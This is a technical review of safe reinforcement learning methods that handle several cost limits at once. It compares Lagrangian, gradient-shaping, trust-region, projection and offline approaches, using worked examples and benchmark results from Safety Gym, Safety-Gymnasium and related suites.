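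Random choice earned the most reward in most cases but exceeded the limits in 21 of the 24 Circle pairs, often by a factor of two or three. Its rewards are high mostly because the limits barely restrain the agent. Yao and colleagues suggest that when one type of cost dominates, random draws concentrate on that type and neglect the others. That may explain some of the results with three limits. It is less convincing with two, one on a boundary cost and one on a speed cost, unless the relative size of the costs matters. Low weights on the costs don't fully explain the violations either, because GradS gives the costs no more weight for the same multipliers and exceeds the limits by much less.

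The evidence that redundant limits cause excess caution is mixed. With PPO on Car-Circle, adding earned a reward of 137 at a normalised worst cost of 0.61, while GradS earned 221 at 1.04. This fits excess caution, because adding earned much less reward and left a large part of the allowance unused. The Drone results also fit, but less clearly. But with SAC on Car-Circle, adding earned only 35 at a worst cost of 5.57, and with PPO on Point-Goal it earned 1.54 at 1.03, compared with 16.74 at 0.84 for GradS. The agent did not trade reward for safety in these two cases, since it did worse on both.

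With three limits, the results are close to what the account of conflicting constraints predicts. SAC with adding earned a reward of 0.06 on Ball-Circle, with a worst cost of 3.57, and −66 on Car-Circle, with a worst cost of 5.23. GradS earned 253 and 200 on the same tasks, with worst costs of 0.14 and 1.18. A robot that earns almost nothing on a task that rewards fast laps is probably hardly moving, and the limit it breaks is then likely the one on low speed. This is an inference from the rewards, because the normalised worst cost doesn't identify the broken limit.

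Yao and colleagues also increased the number of constraints in Ball-Circle by adding near-copies of the existing ones, and evaluated ten episodes for each of five seeds. The adding method and the most-violated rule failed to learn safe policies. Random choice learned policies that earned high reward but broke limits. GradS performed about the same throughout. The test suits GradS, which discards near-copies. The copies also put the adding method at a disadvantage, since each one acts like a larger multiplier step size, and they make random choice less likely to draw the low-speed cost if most of the copies are of other costs. Unrelated new constraints would be a harder test for GradS, because it would discard fewer of them.

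Yao and colleagues designed the tasks to contain redundant and conflicting constraints, tuned GradS and ran the competing rules themselves, which is a common weakness in papers that introduce a method. They did not report a version of GradS that only discards gradients or only rescales them, so their main results don't show which part of the method produces the improvement. They name one drawback, the extra computation. GradS needs a separate gradient for each cost, and with ten costs there are up to 45 pairs to compare.

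### Sensitivity to multiplier settings

Multipliers are hard to set even with a single cost. OmniSafe's documentation page *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a poor starting value or step size can lead to low reward or exceeded cost limits. Xu and colleagues point out that the standard update also reacts late, so a multiplier that has grown large keeps pushing the policy away from a cost for some time after the policy has met the limit.

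Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the resulting oscillation to the multiplier update, which adds up past violations, a method known as integral control. Their proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update keeps this running sum and adds two terms. One uses the current excess over the limit to speed up the response, and the other uses the latest increase in cost so that the multiplier can react before the cost reaches its limit. The PID update improved results on Safety Gym, but it requires tuning three settings instead of a single step size.

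*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a further source of instability. For a fixed policy with average cost c and limit d, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the multiplier is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. Its minimum is at zero when c is below d and at the largest allowed multiplier when c is above d. With a limit of 25 and a maximum multiplier of 10, the minimizing multiplier jumps from 0 to 10 as the average cost rises from 24.9 to 25.1, even when the cost estimate is exact. Adding a term proportional to λ² makes the response continuous, so that the multiplier grows with the size of the excess. The standard update avoids the jump by changing the multiplier in small steps, which causes the delay that Xu and colleagues describe.

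Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough measurements in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each with one cost, using ten seeds per setting. They tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each task to map the reward available at each level of cost. They also compared the best fixed multiplier with the standard update and the PID update at two cost limits per task. The experiments took 2,480 training runs in total.

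The best multiplier varied widely between tasks, and neither update was consistently better. On the Button task with the Point robot and a limit of 10, only the standard update met the limit, with an average cost of 7.78 compared with 15.56 for the PID update. When the limit was 25, only the PID update met it, with an average cost of 24.85 compared with 26.73 for the standard update. Over all 16 combinations of task and limit, the standard update kept average cost within the limit 12 times and the PID update 9 times. Spoor and colleagues tested only one group of PID settings, with the derivative part switched off, so better tuning might improve the PID results.

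A three-limit task needs three multipliers to settle at the same time, and in the results with one cost, even a single multiplier often settles at the wrong value. Which of two update methods is better can depend on the cost limit within a single task, so the ranking of the four combining rules may also depend on it. Yao and colleagues publish results for one set of limits per task. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, such as 20 and 150 for the Point robot's Circle task, where reward rises steeply with the allowed cost up to about 20 and only slowly after that.

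Newer update methods are presented as needing less tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) borrows another technique from control engineering and tests two of its settings at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on a racing-car version of the Goal task. Every value did better than the standard and PID updates, though one still had a violation rate of about 70 per cent. Like the work of Spoor and colleagues, these experiments adjust a multiplier and do not compare ways of combining several cost gradients.

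### Later work on gradient conflict

Later research supports Yao and colleagues' diagnosis more than their ranking of the rules. Lim and Yoo (2026) present the closest successor method in *LOCU* and test it with the same constraint configurations. They agree that summed gradients can cancel or reinforce one another, which destabilises the multipliers. But they object to how GradS measures similarity, and they point out that GradS does not reduce the number of settings a designer must tune as constraints are added.

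One objection to cosine similarity is that it treats all network weights alike, although changing one weight may alter the agent's behaviour far more than changing another by the same amount. Suppose two cost gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.8, so with a threshold of, say, 0.7, GradS would treat them as redundant and discard one. Now suppose that, by the usual measure of distance between policies, a small change in the first weight counts nine times as much as an equal change in the second. Corrected for this, the similarity is (9/9 − 1) / (9/9 + 1) = 0, so the constraints are independent and GradS would have discarded a gradient that carries different information from the one it kept.

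LOCU makes this correction. It also merges nearly parallel gradients only to keep the calculation stable and still enforces their constraints, whereas GradS ignores a discarded constraint for the whole update. Lim and Yoo report results for two difficult settings, one with few policies that meet all the limits and one with strongly interacting constraints. LOCU met every limit in both and lost about 21 per cent of its return. The baselines lost between 26 and 49 per cent in one setting and between 13 and 32 per cent in the other, and often broke limits. These results suggest that a method outside the penalty family, here a trust-region method, can do better on this kind of task. The summary figures treat the baselines as a group, so they don't show whether GradS still beats adding, random choice or the most-violated rule.

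Most other recent work on gradient conflict deals with the reward and a single cost. *KFCPO* (2025) blends the two gradients according to how close the agent is to its limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) looks for an exploration direction that improves both reward and cost. Neither addresses cases where slowing down helps the agent meet one limit but makes it violate another.

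In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) merge several constraints into one measure of risk before computing a gradient. A setting determines whether this measure is close to the largest violation or blends all the violations. When the direction that raises reward and the direction that lowers risk are more than 90 degrees apart, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other and combines what is left. GradS would instead discard a conflicting gradient entirely.

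On four Goal tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds each, the cone-constrained method had much lower violation rates than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (4.9 against 46.5 per cent with the Point robot, and 0.5 against 48.5 per cent with the Car robot). It also earned more reward with both robots. Hao and colleagues cite GradS but do not compare their method with it. They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, each update that resolves a conflict raises the reward and lowers the merged risk. The proof does not cover the separate constraints, so the violation of one can still grow if a larger fall in another lowers the merged risk.

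## Trust-region methods and learning from recorded data

Penalty methods tend to correct violations late. Trust-region methods instead predict how an update will affect every cost before making it, and choose among the updates that should keep all the costs within their limits. With several limits, such an update may not exist, and later trust-region methods differ mainly in how they recover when it doesn't.

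### The trust-region step

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, CPO, which allows any number of cost limits. Gu and colleagues later extended it to teams of agents. After a large change, a policy visits different states, so cost estimates from the old policy's episodes no longer apply. CPO therefore searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most a small average amount δ, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

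In practice, the algorithm replaces the reward and each cost with a linear function of the change in the network's weights, Δθ. Lim and Yoo write the resulting problem in this form:

maximise ∇J_r · Δθ subject to ∇J_ci · Δθ ≤ d_i − J_ci for every i, and ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ δ

The difference d_i − J_ci is the slack in limit i. If the average vase cost is 8 and the limit is 10, the update may raise the predicted cost by at most 2. If the average is 13, the update must lower the predicted cost by at least 3. The matrix F measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the agent's behaviour, so the last condition keeps the new policy inside the trust region.

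Lim and Yoo prove that there is always a best step that is a combination of the reward and cost gradients, rescaled by F. With three limits, the solver therefore has to find only four numbers, even if the network has thousands of weights. It can also ignore any limit that would still hold after the longest allowed step in the direction that raises that cost fastest.

Achiam and colleagues bound how far one update can overshoot. If the new policy solves the problem in its form before linearisation, cost i is at most

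d_i + √(2δ) γ ε_i / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, and ε_i is the largest difference in any state between the expected future cost of the new policy's actions and that of the old policy's. The bound is loose at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_i = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, although a cost of 0 or 1 per step can't add up to more than 100 after discounting. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that provably never breaks a limit if the first policy meets them all. They did not use it because its steps become very small when γ is close to 1.

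### When several limits leave no allowed step

Each limit removes part of the trust region. A policy that far exceeds a limit may be unable to get back under it in one update. With two limits, the update can fail to satisfy both even when it could easily satisfy either one alone.

The earlier policy with two weights has a high-speed gradient of (1, 0) and a low-speed gradient of (−0.6, 0.8). In this example, F is the identity matrix, a step can have a length of at most 1, and the policy exceeds both limits by 0.5. A step of length 0.5 would meet either limit alone. To meet both, the first weight must fall by at least 0.5, which raises the low-speed cost by 0.3, so the second weight must fall by at least 1. The shortest such step is (−0.5, −1), which has a length of about 1.12 and is therefore outside the trust region.

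The limits may still be compatible, and a policy that meets both may be two or three updates away. But the current optimisation problem has no solution, so it gives no direction for the next update. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023) point out in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* that this can happen at the start of training, depending on the initial policy.

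One option is to lower one cost that exceeds its limit at a time, as the method of Xu and colleagues does. In the example, a full-length step against the high-speed gradient lowers the high-speed cost by 1 but raises the low-speed cost by 0.6. The next update then has to undo part of that step.

### Gradient integration

Kim and colleagues handle all the limits in one recovery step, which they call gradient integration. Their algorithm, safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC), uses the ordinary trust-region update whenever one exists. Otherwise it drops the bound on the step's length and looks for the shortest step g that meets every linearised limit:

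minimise ½ gᵀHg subject to ∇F_k · g + c_k ≤ 0 for every k

H has the same role as the matrix F above, and F_k is the measure of cost k. c_k is the required reduction in cost k, including a small safety margin ζ. When a cost is far enough below its limit, c_k is negative and the cost may rise a little. SDAC caps c_k at the largest reduction that a full-length step aimed only at that cost could achieve, since otherwise a cost with a large gradient could dominate. If the step is too long for the trust region, the algorithm shortens it and keeps its direction.

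In the example, with no safety margin, the shortest step is (−0.5, −1), and shortening it to length 1 gives (−0.45, −0.89). Both costs then fall by 0.45 out of the required 0.5, and the next update can easily remove the rest.

Kim and colleagues prove that repeated gradient integration reaches a policy that meets all the limits in a finite number of updates. The proof requires a small enough trust region, a policy that meets every limit with the margin ζ to spare, and costs that are each a convex function of the policy's weights. They defend convexity as a common assumption in research on multi-task learning, but costs are not generally convex in a neural network's weights, so training could still get stuck.

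SDAC can also limit the mean total cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation, which is stricter than limiting the mean alone. A setting α determines the multiple, which is zero at α = 1 and about 1.27 at α = 0.25. At α = 0.25, a policy with a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 would count as 27.7, above a limit of 25. To estimate the standard deviation, SDAC trains networks that predict the whole distribution of future cost.

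On simulated walking robots with several limits, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the second-best methods to satisfy all of them. On Safety Gym tasks with one limit, it had 1.78 times fewer violations than the second-best methods. The first figure is more relevant here, but it measures how soon training meets all the limits at once. A method can do this early and still break a limit in some of its final policies.

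Lim and Yoo later tested SDAC's update against their own method, LOCU, on two walking robots, the two-legged Cassie and the four-legged Laikago. All the methods used the same kind of network to predict costs, so the comparison is mostly between the updates. Each robot had limits on tilting too far, sinking too low and stepping out of rhythm. Training began from policies that broke several limits at once. SDAC's update and LOCU both met all three limits consistently and earned the highest returns.

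The result changed when Lim and Yoo gave Cassie a navigation task and added limits on speed, contact with hazards and energy use. Tilt and height exceeded their limits by a factor of about 30, and their gradients were far larger than those for energy and hazards. SDAC's update gave heavy weights to costs where the weights had little effect, and almost none to the costs that most needed correcting. A more modern solver helped only partly, although it reported inaccurate solutions in only 2 of about 24,900 updates. Lim and Yoo therefore blame the optimisation problem itself, which is numerically unstable when gradients differ so much in size. Expressing the gradients in LOCU's coordinates brought the results close to LOCU's own, though some limits were violated.

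LOCU instead recovers by combining the gradients of the costs that exceed their limits, using weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless this gradient is zero, a small step against it lowers all of these costs. LOCU moves as far in that direction as it can without exceeding, in the linear model, any limit that the policy already meets. In the two-weight example, LOCU takes the same step as gradient integration because the gradients are equally long and the policy exceeds both limits by the same amount.

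LOCU's developers ran these tests, and the six-limit task has the differences in scale that LOCU is meant to handle. The results still show that success with three limits may not carry over to six. They are also evidence against the penalty methods, because PPO with multipliers often failed to follow the track on the Circle tasks with two limits, with or without gradient shaping. Lim and Yoo left it out of their later tests.

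### Projection onto one limit at a time

Another family of methods splits each update into two steps. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first updates the policy to raise reward, ignoring the limits. If the new policy breaks a limit, the method projects it back to the nearest policy that meets the limit. Over several control tasks, Yang and colleagues report more than 3.5 times less constraint violation than earlier methods and about 15 per cent more reward.

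With several limits, an algorithm can project onto each in turn, but Lim and Yoo show that the result then depends on the order. To illustrate this with the same two gradients as before, suppose the policy now meets both limits, each cost may rise by up to 0.2, and the reward step is (0.6, 0.8).

| Method | Final step | Rise in high-speed cost | Rise in low-speed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed first, then low speed | (0.39, 0.54) | 0.39 | 0.20 |
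| Low speed first, then high speed | (0.20, 0.74) | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Both limits solved together | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Projecting the step onto each limit in turn satisfies the last limit but breaks the other one. Repeating the cycle would bring the step closer and closer to meeting both limits, but would take more computation. If the two gradients pointed in similar directions, a single pass could satisfy both limits. However, Lim and Yoo show that if the policy starts within its limits, each projection also shortens the step, so the agent may learn more slowly than it needs to.

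*Multi-constraint reinforcement learning in complex robot environments* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents First-Order Projection-based Multi-Constraint Optimization (FPMCO), a projection method for several limits. According to a 2026 notice from the publisher, Frontiers Journals, under the same title, FPMCO splits the problem into smaller ones and uses KL divergence to project onto the set of policies that meets each limit. The method is first-order because it uses only gradients. It avoids the second-order calculations behind the matrix F, so it takes less computation and is easier to implement.

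Han and colleagues also built Safe Constrained Isaac Gym, a benchmark for several limits. Frontiers Journals reports that FPMCO earned higher rewards there than other algorithms while meeting multiple limits, but it gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the results for SDAC and LOCU. If FPMCO projects onto each limit only once per update, the problem in the table could affect it whenever two limits conflict.

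### Learning from recorded data

All these methods let the agent act while it is still learning, so it may break its limits many times before it finds a good policy. Offline learning avoids this by training only on recorded behaviour. But the agent then can't try an action to see what it costs, so its estimates for actions that are rare in the recordings may be badly wrong.

One approach treats control as a prediction problem, similar to predicting the next word in a text. The constrained decision transformer, a 2023 method for a single cost limit, takes as input recent states and actions, along with two numbers for each step. The return-to-go is the reward still to come in the episode, and the cost-to-go is the cost still to come. Both are known in a finished recording, and the network learns which action the recorded agent took for each pair of values. To use the trained network, an operator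 sets the first return-to-go to a target return and the first cost-to-go to the cost limit. After each step, the program subtracts the reward earned from the return-to-go and the cost incurred from the cost-to-go.

With several limits, there is one cost-to-go token for each. Suppose the target return is 800 and the limits are 20 for collisions and 10 for speeding. After a step with a reward of 2 and one collision, the tokens are 798, 19 and 10. The operator can change the limits without retraining, which the penalty and trust-region methods generally don't allow. However, the limits are only inputs to a network that imitates recorded behaviour, and nothing in the procedure forces the actions to stay within them. The operator must also choose a target return compatible with every limit. If the target is too high, the network tends to favour reward and exceed the limits.

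### CORMA's experts, router and decoder

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) estimates the target return from the remaining cost allowances, so the operator doesn't have to guess it. The system has three parts, trained one after another.

The action decoder reads the last 50 steps, including one cost-to-go token per limit, and outputs a probability distribution over actions. It is a Mamba network, a type of sequence model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, rather than with the square of the length as in a transformer. This difference matters more as extra limits add tokens.

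The experts are smaller Mamba networks, one for each limit. Each expert receives only its own cost-to-go and predicts a normal distribution over achievable returns. To train the expert for a given cost, Ni and colleagues keep the half of the recordings with the lowest totals for that cost and then, from that half, the fifth with the highest reward. Because they filter on one cost at a time, a recording with few collisions can enter the collision expert's data even if the robot was speeding throughout.

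The router combines the predictions. From the current state and the fraction of each allowance that remains, it computes a weight α_i for each expert, and the weights sum to 1. If expert i predicts a mean of μ_i with variance σ_i², the combined distribution has the mean

μ = Σ (α_i μ_i / σ_i²) / Σ (α_i / σ_i²)

CORMA draws the target return from this distribution and passes it to the decoder. Suppose one expert predicts a return of 600 with a standard deviation of 50, another predicts 400 with a standard deviation of 25, and the weights are equal. The combined mean is 440, which is closer to the more certain prediction. It is still above 400, so the formula doesn't automatically use the return predicted for the strictest limit. The router can bring the mean close to that return by giving its expert nearly all the weight.

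On four tasks with three limits, Ni and colleagues compared training the parts separately with training them all together. Training them together gave a slightly higher average reward (90.4 compared with 89.4, on a scale from 0 to 100) but raised the average normalised worst cost from 0.94 to 2.48. They suggest this is because the router can't learn useful weights while the experts' predictions keep changing.

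### Results on ten tasks

The main comparison uses recordings from OSRL, a public collection of data for offline safe reinforcement learning. Two of the ten tasks have two limits, and the other eight are "-v3" tasks, which add a limit on low speed. Each result is an average over 5 seeds and 20 episodes.

The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average normalised worst cost was at most 1, and the number on which it was at most 1.05. The last column gives each method's worst result on any task.

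| Method | Approach | At most 1 | At most 1.05 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | Experts, router and Mamba decoder | 10 | 10 | 0.98 |
| CAPS | Switches between trained policies | 7 | 8 | 1.20 |
| CCAC | Gives the limits to the policy as inputs | 7 | 7 | 1.34 |
| OASIS | Reshapes the data towards safe behaviour | 5 | 7 | 1.78 |
| PDCA | One multiplier per limit | 2 | 2 | 1.79 |
| POCE | Cautious value estimates for several limits | 1 | 5 | 1.42 |
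| BCQ-Lag | One multiplier per limit | 1 | 2 | 2.88 |
| BC-Safe | Imitates only safe recordings | 1 | 2 | 1.98 |
| CDT-MC | Decision transformer with several cost tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.91 |
| CoPDT-MC | Decision transformer that prioritises limits | 1 | 1 | 1.91 |
| BEAR-Lag | One multiplier per limit | 0 | 2 | 2.76 |

Judged by these averages, only CORMA met all the limits on every task. Ni and colleagues also tested reduced versions of it. A version with a transformer as its decoder succeeded on six tasks, a version without experts or a router on four, and a version with one expert for all the limits on none. The separate experts therefore seem to matter more than the choice of decoder, although CORMA needed both the experts and its own decoder to succeed on all ten tasks.

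The baselines suit the test less well than the table suggests. POCE was the only recent baseline built for several limits. Ni and colleagues adapted most of the others, for example by adding a multiplier for each extra limit or a cost token to the input, so a weak result may be due to the adaptation as much as to the original method. A slightly looser threshold would also change POCE's count, because POCE missed by 3 per cent or less on four tasks.

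CORMA's own margins are narrow. It was 11 per cent below the limit on two tasks and between 2 and 8 per cent below it on the other eight. The results table doesn't show the spread between seeds. Five runs with worst costs of 0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 1.03 and 1.05 would average 0.97 and count as a success, even though two of the five policies broke a limit.

More detailed results cover the Circle tasks for Ball, Car and Drone. Each task has a version with two limits and one with three, and the results cover five combinations of limits for each version, all of which appear in the training data. With two limits, CORMA and its closest competitors on these tasks, CAPS and CCAC, met both in all 15 settings. With a third limit, on low speed, CORMA met all three in 11 of 15 settings, compared with 4 for CAPS and 5 for CCAC.

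Two of CORMA's four failures were narrow, with costs of 1.01 and 1.02. The other two were on Car-Circle, both at 1.09, although CORMA's worst cost on that task was 0.97 in the main comparison. The perfect score on ten tasks therefore depends partly on which limits Ni and colleagues chose for each task.

Another experiment tested whether CORMA only copies recordings that already meet every limit. Ni and colleagues removed all such recordings from the data for 12 tasks, so the system had to combine pieces of behaviour from recordings that each broke at least one limit. CORMA still met the limits on all 12 tasks, with worst costs between 0.93 and 0.98. The version with a transformer decoder succeeded on five tasks, the adapted decision transformer on one, and the version without experts on none. This is stronger evidence than the main table that CORMA can meet all the limits at once, because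 copying any whole recording would have broken at least one.

### Limits that change together

Ni and colleagues also tested the trained policies, without further training, on combinations of limits that do not appear in the training data. They measured how far a new combination is from a familiar one by the root mean square of the relative changes in the limits. For example, limits of 21, 21 and 19 are 5 per cent away from familiar limits of 20, 20 and 20. The changes included tightening or loosening all the limits together, changing one alone, and tightening some while loosening others.

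The broadest version of this test covers nine tasks with three limits each, and every new combination is within 5 per cent of a familiar one.

| Method | Tasks with all limits met | Average normalised worst cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 9 | 0.97 | 82.4 |
| CORMA with a transformer decoder | 3 | 1.20 | 81.9 |
| CORMA without experts or router | 2 | 1.48 | 82.1 |
| CDT-MC | 0 | 1.85 | 85.2 |

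The changes are small. Even if only one of the three limits changes, it can move by at most about 9 per cent, from 20 to 21.7 or 18.3. Ni and colleagues tried larger changes, up to 15 per cent by the same measure, but only on the Drone robot's Circle task. CORMA kept all three costs within their limits there too, while the other methods' violations grew with the size of the change. The results do not show what would happen if an operator halved one limit and doubled another.

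CORMA also did better on some unfamiliar combinations than on familiar ones. On Car-Circle with three limits, its worst cost was 0.97 in the new test, compared with 1.09 in two of the five familiar settings. How hard a combination is to satisfy may therefore matter more than whether it is new, and a test that makes small changes around a few starting points can easily miss the hard combinations.

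Ni and colleagues also derive a bound on how far CORMA's costs can be from those of an ideal policy that meets the limits. The bound grows with the square of the episode's length because small errors in the predicted tokens accumulate. For an episode of 1,000 steps with costs of 0 or 1, a total prediction error of 0.001 per step allows a gap of 999, almost the largest possible, so the evidence for CORMA comes from its experiments rather than this bound.

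The nine-task test omits CAPS and CCAC, CORMA's two closest competitors in the main comparison. Both can adjust to new limits without retraining, and CCAC does so by taking the limits as inputs. The test shows that the experts and router improve on a plain decision transformer, but not whether CORMA adapts to new combinations better than the strongest existing methods.

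## How much reward the cost limits take away

An agent can often meet all its cost limits by giving up most of its task, so results on whether it meets them all at once are hard to interpret without the reward. Published scores usually combine two sources of lost reward. The limits may rule out high-reward behaviour for any agent, and the training method may find a policy far worse than the best one the limits allow.

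### Ranking policies by reward and cost

Ray and colleagues first rank all agents that break a limit below those that meet it. Among agents that meet the limit, one dominates another if it is better on either reward or cost and at least as good on the other. This second comparison uses the average cost per step over all of training, so thousands of early collisions still count against an agent that later learns to be safe. Many later papers simplify this step by comparing only final rewards once the average cost is below the limit.

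Suppose the cost limit is 25. Policy F earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 22, G earns 18 at a cost of 10, H earns 17 at a cost of 12, and J earns 30 at a cost of 26. J ranks last despite its high reward because its cost exceeds the limit. G dominates H, but neither F nor G dominates the other, so F and G form the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. With several limits, the frontier has one dimension for reward and one for each cost.

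An experiment measures the frontier from only the policies that training found, out of all possible policies. A better algorithm may later find a policy that earns more reward at the same cost, so the measured frontier is a lower bound on the reward available.

### The multiplier as a price

At the exact solution of a constrained problem, each Lagrange multiplier is the extra reward the best policy could earn, per unit of relaxation, if the designer relaxed the corresponding limit slightly. If the best policy stays strictly below a limit, that limit does not bind and its multiplier is zero.

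The robot with three routes can illustrate this if each route also has a vase cost.

| Route | Reward | Hazard cost | Vase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 60 | 4 |
| Careful | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With limits of 25 for hazards and 10 for vases, the best policy takes the fast route in one episode out of eight. It uses the whole hazard limit and averages a reward of 6.5 and a vase cost of 2.25. Raising the hazard limit to 29 would let the robot take the fast route in 22.5 per cent of episodes and earn 6.9. That is 0.4 more reward for four more units of hazard cost, so the hazard multiplier is 0.1. Raising the vase limit would gain nothing, so the vase multiplier is 0 and adding that limit to the task took away no reward.

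With a vase limit of 2.1, the robot could take the fast route in only 5 per cent of episodes, and it would earn 6.2 with a hazard cost of 22. The vase limit would then bind instead of the hazard limit, with a vase multiplier of 2 and a hazard multiplier of 0. The reward lost to an extra limit therefore depends on how tight it is and which other limits already bind, not just on the number of limits.

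Tightening a limit also takes away more reward when the limit is already tight. With the vase limit back at 10, tightening the hazard limit from 35 to 25 lowers the reward by 1.0, and tightening it from 25 to 15 lowers it by another 2.0, because at 15 the robot has to stand still in a quarter of its episodes.

These rates of reward loss hold only at the exact optimum. In practice, multipliers often settle at the wrong value, and penalty methods can lose reward to redundant constraints, for which the true rate is zero. The last multiplier in a training log is therefore a poor estimate of how much reward a limit takes away.

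### The Safety Gym baselines of 2019

Ray and colleagues published the first broad set of scores, covering all 18 Safety Gym tasks with three seeds each and a single limit of 25 on the combined costs. They divided each return by that of unconstrained PPO on the same task, so a score of 0.24 means the agent got 24 per cent of PPO's return. Each cell in the table gives this normalised return and then the normalised violation, which is the agent's excess over the cost limit divided by PPO's excess.

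| Tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.240 / 0.026 | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.784 / 0.593 |
| Level 1 | 0.354 / 0.034 | 0.509 / 0.024 | 0.946 / 0.757 |
| Level 2 | 0.126 / 0.019 | 0.153 / 0.013 | 0.621 / 0.428 |
| Point | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 1.005 / 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.794 / 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.000 / 0.021 | 0.054 / 0.019 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

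CPO kept the most reward but removed only about 40 per cent of PPO's excess cost, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods. The Lagrangian methods' violations are small, and even small fluctuations around the limit give a score slightly above zero, because the measure counts only overshoots.

TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.509 on level 1 to 0.153 on level 2. Unconstrained TRPO scored 1.127 and 1.061 on the same levels, so the harder rooms alone do not explain the drop. With more unsafe objects under the same limit, the agent had to give up much more reward. This comparison does not measure the effect of adding a limit, because level 2 changes the room and counts any new kind of hazard toward the same cost.

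Doggo, the four-legged robot, learned to walk well without a cost limit but earned almost no reward with one, even after 100 million training steps, ten times as many as the other robots had. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. The near-zero scores show that training failed, so they are weak evidence of how much reward a safe walking policy could earn. Ray and colleagues also tuned the settings by hand and warn that the scores are not the best each method could achieve.

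### A limit of zero

A limit of 25 allows some unsafe behaviour in every episode. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that this is reasonable for costs such as battery use, but not for collisions with people. They set the limit to zero for ten existing algorithms and compared them with their own method, SB-TRPO, on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five of them at level 2. Each task has one cost and one limit, and each result is an average over five seeds.

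SB-TRPO first calculates the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. It requires each update to achieve a fixed share of that reduction, 75 per cent in the main experiments, and raises reward within that constraint. CPO leaves reward out of its updates until it can find one that meets the limit.

In a two-step example from Wagner and colleagues, CPO can earn less reward than the cost limit allows. The agent earns a reward only by entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy always enters that state and takes the safe action, earning the full reward at zero cost. But while the agent still sometimes picks the unsafe action, entering the second state more often raises the expected cost, so CPO never increases the probability of entering. If the initial policy enters half the time, CPO can never earn more than half of the best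 safe reward.

Wagner and colleagues report the percentage of episodes with no unsafe step. They also report the "safe reward", which is the average return when every episode with an unsafe step counts as zero. The table gives the safe reward and then the percentage of safe episodes for four of the tasks. FOCOPS is a first-order method related to CPO.

| Method | Car Circle | Car Push | Point Goal | Car Goal |
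|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 99% | 0.38 / 71% | 1.6 / 68% | 1.4 / 66% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11 / 81% | −0.19 / 89% | 0.09 / 79% | 0.23 / 75% |
| CPO | 0.96 / 99% | −1.3 / 93% | −1.3 / 86% | −0.73 / 82% |
| FOCOPS | 8.1 / 96% | 0.05 / 72% | 2.2 / 34% | 1.6 / 27% |

CPO had more safe episodes than SB-TRPO on both Goal tasks, but its rewards were negative. These tasks reward the robot for moving towards the goal and penalise it for moving away, so a robot that never moved would have received zero reward, which is more than CPO received.

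No method came close to meeting the cost limit of zero on the Push and Goal tasks. On Point Goal, SB-TRPO had an average cost of 18 and still did something unsafe in about a third of its episodes. Its return was 2.4, about a third of the 7.2 achieved by CUP, a projection method that largely failed to control the cost and had a cost of 110.

Further gains in safety greatly reduce reward in this range. In a variant of SB-TRPO that uses learned value networks, raising the required share from 75 to 80 per cent increased safe episodes on Point Goal from 51 to 69 per cent, but cut the safe reward from 5.0 to 1.7.

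### More hazards under the same limit

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to train each method with ten seeds for 500 million steps. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each task sums its unsafe events into one cost with a limit of 25, so CRAX also tests one limit at a time.

The effect of adding hazards is especially clear in two tasks, because unconstrained PPO earns about the same return at every level. In Reacher Reach, a robot arm must touch a target without crossing marked areas. In Spider Lift, a six-legged robot walks forward and incurs a cost whenever a restricted foot touches the floor. P3O is a PPO variant whose penalty grows while the policy exceeds the limit. Each cell gives the return and then the cost.

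| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, 4 hazards | 205.9 / 84.8 | 100.2 / 23.9 | 98.6 / 24.6 | 149.4 / 24.6 |
| Reach, 7 hazards | 203.6 / 74.1 | 66.6 / 24.9 | 139.3 / 24.7 | 177.5 / 24.6 |
| Reach, 10 hazards | 206.2 / 105.6 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 47.5 / 20.8 | 125.4 / 24.2 |
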